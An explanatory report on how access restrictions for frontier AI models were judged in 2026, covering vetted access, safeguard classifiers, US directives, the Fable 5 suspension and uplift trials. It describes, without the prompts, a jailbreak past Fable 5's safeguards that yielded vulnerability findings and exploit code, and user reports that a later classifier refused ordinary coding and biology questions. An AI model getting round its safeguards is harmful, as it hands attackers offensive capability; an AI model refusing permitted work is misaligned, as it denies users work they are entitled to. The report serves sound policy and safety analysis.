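# Evaluating access restrictions on powerful AI systems without controlled evidence

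## What is an access restriction, and why is there no controlled trial of one?

An access restriction is a rule or company decision that limits who may use an AI model, for what purpose, in what form, or from what date. During 2026, such restrictions became a regular part of releasing the most capable models. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic reserve some abilities for users whose identity and purpose they have checked, and the US government has intervened in several releases. Most of these cases concern computer security, where, for example, a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software helps both the engineer who wants to repair it and the criminal who wants to exploit it.

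Even a restriction that works also stops people who meant no harm, so whoever imposes one would like to know whether the harm prevented outweighs the use lost. The standard way to settle such questions in medicine is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people or places to a treatment or a comparison group and then compare the outcomes. Nobody has run one on an access restriction as a whole, so decisions rest on weaker evidence. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, complained that work on the subject relied on theoretical risks and benefits because data were generally lacking. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concludes that uninhibited access to powerful models significantly increases risk, based on closed-door working groups, a survey, interviews and staff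 research. The conclusion may well be right, but none of those methods measures what happens when access widens or narrows.

### What restrictions limit

An access restriction can limit who can reach a model, for which purposes, how the degree of access changes over time, and the form in which the developer supplies the model. The first three come from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to describe a release.

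Providers usually limit who may use a model through vetted access, which they give only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Companies often call this "trusted access". Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, asks for details of the applicant and their organisation, a description of their security work, and a declaration about their security controls. Anthropic may turn down organisations that it cannot verify, or whose customers might pass the capability on, and it may later narrow or withdraw access. OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, includes a government ID check. Since September 2026, individual members must also log in with a cryptographic key held on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

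Governments can also restrict access by nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a US directive in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company complied by switching both off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that barring only foreign nationals is difficult partly because businesses build models into internal tools and automated agents, so a request may not come from a logged-in person.

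Safeguard classifiers enforce limits on what a model can be used for. They are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the publicly available Claude models have conservative safeguards that block most security work, and the company is still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests they block. Vetted users face fewer blocks, so an approved analyst and a member of the public can type the same request into the same model and get different results.

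The form in which a model is released determines whether other limits on access can be enforced. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor or withdraw access. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, lets people download its weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot recall the copies. Kapoor and colleagues point out that, by default, the developer also does not see what users do with them. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights soon spread to the public.

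Limits on timing include staged release, delay and withdrawal. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI first opened its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers approved by the Trump administration, and expected wider availability within weeks. Anthropic moved more slowly with Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws. The company's partner programme, Project Glasswing, had around 50 organisations in April 2026, and about 150 more joined in June, according to *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* (Aydogan, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that general release would have to wait for safeguards that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built.

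In practice, an access restriction nearly always combines several measures. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into tiers, would keep the strongest deployable systems behind hosted interfaces or formal agreements, with identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access. Combining measures is sensible engineering, but it makes evaluation harder because evaluators could not tell which measure had produced a good result.

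### Testing a component and testing a policy

Anyone who credits a restriction with preventing harm is making a claim about what would have happened without the restriction, or with a different one. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. A controlled trial uses a comparison group to estimate it, and random assignment makes the estimate credible because the two groups then differ only by chance and by the treatment.

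Controlled trials exist for the narrower question of uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the other tools they have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one group gets the model, a similar group does not, and researchers attribute the difference in performance to the model. A trial from March 2026 gave biosecurity knowledge tasks to novices with access to several leading models and to novices with only ordinary internet search.

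Marginal risk is the real-world harm that access to a model adds to what is already possible without it. Uplift, which is measured on a particular task, is only one input to marginal risk. The others are how many people would attempt the harmful act, how many of them would have succeeded without the model, what else stands in their way, and how much damage a success does. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, studies up to early 2024 did not clearly assess marginal risk.

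Even the component trials provide little evidence. The human studies that *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates include laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. Researchers also disagree about what such studies are for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for a statistical threshold ten times stricter than the customary one for claiming a new causal effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), after a pilot with volunteers, rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies and recommends detailed description of how people work with the system. Such description is probably the better guide for designing safeguards, but it is less useful for deciding whether to restrict access, which requires at least a rough effect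 size.

Safeguards can also be tested directly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, five attempts each, with the safeguards set for different classes of user. At the public setting, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the setting for vetted defenders, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. At the setting for professional attack-testing teams, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. So the classifiers separate the tiers, at least on this benchmark. The test did not measure what a determined attacker does after the first refusal, or whether that attacker could have passed the vetting or found a different model.

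A trial of the whole policy would have to begin with those open questions, and it would also need groups that do not affect each other, because random assignment depends on that. Here, both access and protection spread from one group to another. A model that one country allows people to download is available everywhere for as long as copies survive, which is why Kembery and colleagues treat a poor access decision in one place as a risk to all. Anthropic told Aydogan that for most Glasswing partners, a successful attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. When such a partner repairs a flaw, the repair protects people in both the restricted and unrestricted groups, so the difference between the groups shrinks even though the policy has worked.

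Adversaries also respond to the restriction, so an effect measured in the first month may be gone by the tenth. They can open accounts under false names, switch to another provider, or look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that probably no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that someone would likely find a universal one eventually.

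By then the model may have changed as well. The March 2026 biosecurity trial used OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but by October Anthropic was offering vetted users Claude Opus 5.5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that AI systems develop faster than traditional experiments can run, and recommends fixing the model version during a study. This keeps the experiment workable but makes its results somewhat less relevant to newer models.

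Researchers studying access policies mostly have to rely on natural experiments, in which an event outside their control changes access for some people and not for comparable others. In spring 2023, for example, people in Italy lost ChatGPT for about four weeks while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Such events can show a good deal about lost work and workarounds, but almost nothing about catastrophes, which are so rare that none is likely to occur during the period studied.

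### The rare-event problem

Suppose a type of disaster strikes at random, on average once in 50 years, and a restriction halves the rate to once in 100 years. The probability of seeing no disaster in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the yearly rate. The probability of seeing none in 50 years is therefore e^(−1), or about 37%, without the restriction and e^(−0.5), or about 61%, with it.

A society that adopted the restriction and then went 50 years without a disaster would have learned very little about whether the restriction works. That outcome is only about 1.65 times as probable if the restriction works as if it does nothing, so someone who started out 50% confident that it works should end up about 62% confident. Reaching 95% from the absence of disasters alone would take just under 300 years. A disaster would not refute the restriction either, since the chance of at least one in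 50 years is 39% even if the restriction works as intended.

A comparison group is of limited help when disasters are rare. Suppose researchers could split the world into two sealed halves and restrict access in one of them, and that the restriction halved the rate of disasters from one every 100 years to one every 200. By the usual approximation for comparing two rates, the trial would have to run for about 4,700 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the halving at the 5% significance level. The unrestricted half would suffer about 47 disasters on average in that time.

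A restriction's effect is easier to detect when the harm is common. If a restriction halved the number of ordinary network intrusions, the change could show up within months, provided that victims reported intrusions consistently and nothing else changed at the same time. But the case for restricting the most capable models rests largely on rare and very large harms.

### A sum for the whole question

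The considerations so far fit into one line:

**net value = T × (h × s − b) + d − c**

- *h* is the harm per month that access to the model adds, which is its marginal risk expressed as a rate;
- *s* is the share of that harm that the restriction prevents;
- *b* is the benefit that legitimate users lose per month;
- *T* is the number of months for which the restriction works, before a substitute or a workaround defeats it;
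- *d* is the lasting value of defences that people build in the meantime;
- *c* is the cost of administration.

As an invented example, suppose *h* is 10 units a month, *b* is 4, *T* is 8 months, *d* is 5 and *c* is 3. If the restriction prevents half the added harm (*s* = 0.5), its net value is 8 × (5 − 4) + 5 − 3 = 10. If it prevents 30%, its net value is 8 × (3 − 4) + 5 − 3 = −6. A difference in *s* that nobody could reliably detect at present is enough to make the net value negative. Because *T* multiplies the monthly value in brackets, extending a restriction increases its net value only if that monthly value is positive. A restriction that loses value every month can still be worth imposing if *d* is large enough, which is roughly the argument for giving defenders a head start.

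The sum is a simplification, crude in places. It treats harm and benefit as steady monthly flows, although *h* may be an average over many months of no harm and one catastrophe. It puts lives, lost work and money into a common unit and leaves out who bears each. It treats *d* as independent of *T*, even though a longer delay leaves more time for repairs. It also has no term for irreversibility, so it doesn't capture the fact that no one can take back an open-weight release, whereas a government can later lift a restriction on a hosted model.

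The terms also differ in how much of each can be observed. A company can get *c* from its accounts. Refused requests and stalled projects reveal part of *b*, but not the work that people never started. For *d*, there are counts of vulnerabilities found. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that, according to Anthropic, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and that the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But finding a vulnerability prevents an attack only if someone repairs it and an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. *d* should also exclude whatever the same defenders would have repaired under an open release, when they would have had the same model.

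*T* becomes clear only afterwards, if at all. In June 2026, Aydogan reported that Anthropic expected models with similar abilities could be widely available within six to 12 months. The first part of the sum is twice as large at 12 months as at six. The hardest terms to estimate are *h* and *s*. The rare-event problem makes *h* hard to estimate where the stakes are highest. *s* depends on what attackers do, which they have good reason to conceal, and an attacker who gives up leaves much the same trace in a provider's logs as one who has moved to another model.

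## How did governments judge access restrictions in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, the US government shaped four decisions about who could use new AI models. None came with a public estimate of the harm prevented or the use lost. Outsiders learned about the evidence largely from the companies whose models officials restricted, and those companies had an interest in making the risk look small.

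### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself in April 2026, when it limited Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners. It judged a general release too dangerous after seeing how well the model found vulnerabilities.

According to the blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Anthropic wanted to admit more companies to Project Glasswing, but the White House soon refused and Anthropic complied. The post is a second-hand commentary on press reports, and it gives no official reason for the refusal. Thezvi guessed that the White House was either concerned about security or irritated with the European Union, which was pressing Anthropic to include major EU firms. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, thought the refusal did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions favour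 well-connected companies.

Adding a partner creates one more place from which access to the model could leak, but excluding a company leaves it to defend its systems without the model. Weighing these risks requires at least rough estimates of how often partners lose control of their access and how many serious flaws the next partner would fix. If officials had such estimates, they have not become public. Anthropic announced an expansion in early June after all, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had met some condition or the White House had changed its mind.

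### Executive Order 14409

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, the same day as that announcement. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A developer that joins the order's voluntary framework gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, and works with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

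The benchmark measures what a model can do, which is only one input to marginal risk. The order does not require officials to compare a model with existing tools, or to assess how a delay would harm the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that it elsewhere tries to protect.

The 30-day limit seems to have come from bargaining. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order doesn't explain the choice of 30. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks and that major developers may decline to take part. It also warns that the order creates a security risk, because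 sensitive details of many models would accumulate in federal systems, making those systems a target.

The order's voluntary wording probably reflects legal limits as much as any preference for light regulation. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department turned to a different power, export controls.

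### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic says that before the launch, testers from the US and UK governments, private organisations and the company itself spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that none found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

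On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government's public account is short. RUSI quotes a concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and describes a disagreement over whether adversaries could exploit the reported flaw. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally, but the company is the only source for both claims. The National reported that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to raise concerns about the nature of the decision.

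Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models on the material in the report and said that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and named eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

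This argument about marginal risk is strong if the facts are right. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work that evening with GPT-5.5, or with a Chinese model that a letter to Anthropic could not affect. In the sum set out earlier, *h*, the harm that access adds, would be close to zero for this particular behaviour, so restricting access would prevent almost no harm from it.

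But Anthropic is the only source for the facts. The company ran the comparison itself, while its two newest products were off the market because of the report it was assessing. Its post doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. Without success rates, readers can't tell whether a model that "could" produce the demonstration succeeds once in 50 tries or every time, a difference that would matter a great deal to an attacker.

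A defender of the directive could also say that the comparison is irrelevant. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to a few partners because of certain abilities, and only the safeguards kept the public from using them. A bypass within three days of launch is therefore evidence about the safeguards, even if the vulnerabilities it turned up were unremarkable.

Anthropic answered that it had tuned its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that clearly dangerous requests fall well inside the blocked area. It calls these harmless but blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. The company classed the Amazon case as a minor jailbreak and said the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It added that every safeguard in use has narrow bypasses,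 so if governments recalled models over them, essentially no developer could release anything.

The two sides disagree about whether a narrow bypass is a sign that a broad one will follow. Researchers could study this, for instance by checking how often past jailbreaks that began inside the margin later became dangerous. Neither side has published such a study.

### How the government lifted the directive

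On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Lutnick wrote to the company that negotiations had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, again on its own testing. It also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no rate. This admission is easier to believe than the rest because it counts against the company. It also fits the experience of some users, who complained within days that Fable 5 had become more restricted on coding tasks and refused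 basic questions in biology.

Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's comparison. If both of the company's claims hold and Opus 4.8's own safeguards don't refuse the request, the new classifier mostly moved the work from one Anthropic model to another and prevented very little harm. It also interrupted work, and nobody has measured how much.

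The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and its post includes none of CAISI's results. If CAISI thought well of the old safeguards, the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, either did not ask its own testers first or gave their opinion little weight.

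As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give designated officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, to set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a common industry standard. These commitments may well be useful, but they concern future conduct and have no bearing on whether the June bypass was dangerous.

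The dispute also exposed the lack of any shared way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting one. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain**: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth of capability gain**: how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for.
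- **Ease of weaponization**: how little skill, effort and retrying someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability**: how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

Under such a scheme, the Fable 5 bypass would have scored very low on capability gain by Anthropic's account, and officials who disagreed would have had to say which score they would change. The criteria alone cannot yield an estimate of harm, because they leave out how many people are likely to try an attack and how much damage one would do. They also leave out the downsides of the response, so a regulator could score a jailbreak correctly and still not know whether to patch the safeguard or suspend the model. Most of the companies drafting the scale would have their own products rated on it, which is a reason for someone else to do the scoring.

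### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over who chooses

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 also began on 26 June. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and that they had asked it to limit the launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, quotes this explanation. In a statement quoted by The National, OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI objected to the process becoming the long-term default.

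In these accounts, officials apparently acted because they had seen what the models could do, and no reported bypass prompted them. On 8 July, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. John Coleman of FIRE, a US free-speech organisation, had complained to The National that outsiders did not know which factors officials were using to decide who got access, and the clearance did not obviously reveal them.

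People also disagreed about how free OpenAI had been to refuse. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier implicitly threatened every other developer. This is plausible, but the inference rests on timing, and no official is on record making the threat. Some critics had been allies of the administration. Dean Ball, who helped write its AI Action Plan, called federal policy "increasingly draconian and opaque".

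The dispute widened in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

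Both descriptions could be accurate. Under the executive order, a developer may stay out of the framework, but one that joins selects its partners together with the government. A company that has watched a competitor lose its main product for over two weeks may not feel free to stay out. The distinction matters for evaluating the policy because the counterfactual depends on it. Without government selection, the companies might still have restricted the models to short lists of their own instead of releasing them to the public. The effect to measure would then be the difference between those lists and the short lists selected with the government.

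### The unpublished review framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that they had finished it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) added that the White House had no plan to publish the text. It also reported a provision that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once a developer has released them. The framework therefore does not restrict an equally capable model whose weights are already public.

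Some companies have read the White House framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that these were the big companies, that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was asking for the framework to be published. It was still unreleased in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner wrote that it remained unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

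Some of this secrecy is defensible, because developers could train for a published hacking benchmark and attackers could learn from it what officials worry about, but this doesn't justify withholding everything. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether they face a review.

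The White House does not appear to have published the framework since October. Its later steps focused instead on how companies oversee their own models. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that they had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These milestones do not address who may use the models.

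### The European test

European law has a published test for the same kind of decision. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model (Article 91) and evaluate the model (Article 92), with independent experts if it chooses. RUSI sees the published test as the main contrast with the American order, whose threshold is classified.

Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that does not comply risks a fine. The Commission can also request mitigation measures when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the Union. Oddly, the clause on restriction and recall does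 not repeat this more demanding condition. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's commitments binding instead of requesting measures. Article 94 also gives providers procedural rights from EU product law, including a statement of the exact grounds for a measure.

If the Commission had acted on Fable 5, it would have had to state its grounds, which by Anthropic's account the American letter did not do. The word "necessary" would also have raised the question of whether a new classifier would have been enough without a suspension. The test still doesn't require an estimate of net effect, so if the Commission found a serious risk, it could act without calculating what its action would achieve. The word "appropriate" allows it to consider lost use and the availability of similar models, but the article mentions neither.

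### The November rule on remote access to chips

Agencies often estimate the burden of a new regulation, so export rules seem a more likely place to find such a calculation. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control agency announced a rule that limits access to AI by restricting the computing power needed to train and run models. US rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies. The new rule deals with companies that rent the chips' computing power from data centres in other countries.

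A US interim final rule requires suppliers to get a licence when they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). While it tightens control over computing, the rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including an export category for AI model weights that the administration had already said it would not enforce.

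The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives no figure for costs or benefits. If the text of the rule contains an estimate, the agency did not use it to make its case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that the agency also did not quantify how much computing power China had obtained by renting, which is the most the rule could take away. The best available number came from a think tank, the Institute for Progress, which estimated that by the end of 2026 China could have remote access to the equivalent of about one million of Nvidia's H100 chips (range 680,000 to 1.46 million). Even a firm figure would not show how much of that capacity the rule removes or how much Chinese companies replace from elsewhere.

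The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Data-centre operators can tell the agency what the rule costs them only after they have begun to bear those costs. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts whether the agency has the legal authority for the whole rule. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because the announcement describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

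### What kind of evidence officials used

Most of these decisions began with evidence of capability. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was very good at breaking into software, OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do, and a classified benchmark is meant to sort future models by capability. Such tests are only a partial guide to *h*. The Fable directive began instead with a single report, which suggested that the safeguards stopped less than Anthropic had claimed. The report was therefore relevant to *s*, the share of added harm that a restriction prevents. When officials reversed the directive, they had a fix for the problem in that report and company assurances.

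No comparable evidence on lost use is public. In the Fable case, any estimate based on the directive's wording would have been badly wrong, because Americans lost access to the models too. It is unknown whether the Commerce Department foresaw this, but it could have found out by calling Anthropic to ask how it would comply.

Officials may have had classified estimates, and intelligence about attackers would rarely become public. But the Fable directive came three days after the launch, so officials are unlikely to have weighed it fully. Acting that quickly can still be reasonable. A provider can switch a hosted model back on, and if the bypass had given access to everything Mythos 5 could do, two weeks of lost work would have been a small loss by comparison. But that argument justifies a pause to gather evidence, and the only public results of this pause were one company's comparison, without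 its data, and one sentence about CAISI's opinion.

The U.S. government may still try to weigh harms against benefits. In October the president created an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027.

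## How much harm does access add?

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk, which is *h* in the sum when expressed as harm per month. They wrote it for open-weight models, but it also works for hosted ones.

### The marginal-risk framework

The procedure was applied to two kinds of misuse: automatically finding security flaws in software, and sexualizing images of real people without their consent.

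1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse and the people likely to attempt it, because a lone hacker and a state agency have different resources and methods.
2. Describe the existing risk without the model. Hackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models, and abusers had Photoshop. A bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
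3. Describe the existing defences. Companies search their own software for flaws and pay outsiders who report them. Online platforms can take down altered images, although the software that makes them runs on ordinary devices.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk to this starting point. In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated flaw-finding with an open model. For images they found clear harm, because people were adapting open models to depict particular individuals and then passing them to users with no technical skill.
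5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can run a flaw-finding model on their own code. Image models are harder to contain, since many of them run on a phone.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They concluded that open models added little risk in flaw-finding and a considerable amount in altered images.

The verdict on flaw-finding is now dated, and the sixth step helps explain why. The verdict depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026 suggests that the company was no longer confident in the second assumption. By giving the model to defenders first, it was also trying to preserve their advantage in access.

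The procedure does not produce a release decision or a number for *h*. Kapoor and colleagues say that it offers no way to weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. The fourth step requires evidence of added risk, and finding that evidence is most of the difficulty.

### From a test score to harm

The evidence usually begins with a test of what a model can do. For that capability to cause harm, it has to give uplift to some kind of user, the user has to attempt something harmful, the attempt has to succeed, and the success has to do damage. For any one threat:

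**harm per month = attempts × chance of success × damage per success**

*h* is the difference between this product with access and without it. Suppose that without the model there are 100 attempts a month, 2% of them succeed, and each success does 1 unit of damage. The harm is 2 units a month. With the model, there are 150 attempts, 3% succeed, and each success does 1.2 units of damage, so the harm is 5.4 units and *h* is 3.4. A perfect uplift trial would measure only the rise in the success rate from 2% to 3%, which by itself would add 1 unit.

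A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model gives a novice an excellent plan but the novice then fails in the laboratory, the plan has added no harm.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Capability is the easiest part of the chain to measure, especially in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In its test setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Newer models have since exceeded the projections.

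AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) write in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview suggests ranges without active defenders may soon be too easy to be a useful test.

That is a strong capability result, but it doesn't determine *h*. Nobody on such a range notices the intruder and shuts down the connection. The result also doesn't show how many real networks are equally exposed, who would attack them with the model, or what the attackers would do once inside.

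The same skill also helps defenders. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used leading models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for weaknesses. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A criminal with the same models might have found that weakness first.

Even the capability measurements are uncertain. AISI caps how much text a model may process on each task so that results can be compared over time, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside testers often get too little access and time, which can lead them to miss dangerous capabilities or overestimate them. AISI and another testing organisation, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5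 before its release.

### Uplift in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the uplift they provide without that safeguard.

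Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the researchers later added an analysis that pooled all five of the trial's tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals measure different effects and have the same upper end by coincidence.

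Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect, but they also include large effects in either direction. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would complete the core tasks without AI, the first interval is compatible with about 16 to 172 completing them with AI. The trial was also unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

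A non-significant result is weak evidence of safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence testing instead. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter before the study, then check whether the data rule out an effect of that size. The paper's example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. The laboratory trial is quite informative by that standard, because its interval ends well below 5. If a doubling would be enough to justify a restriction, the trial is inconclusive.

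The trial's other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that lead into a finished product. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed in growing cells.

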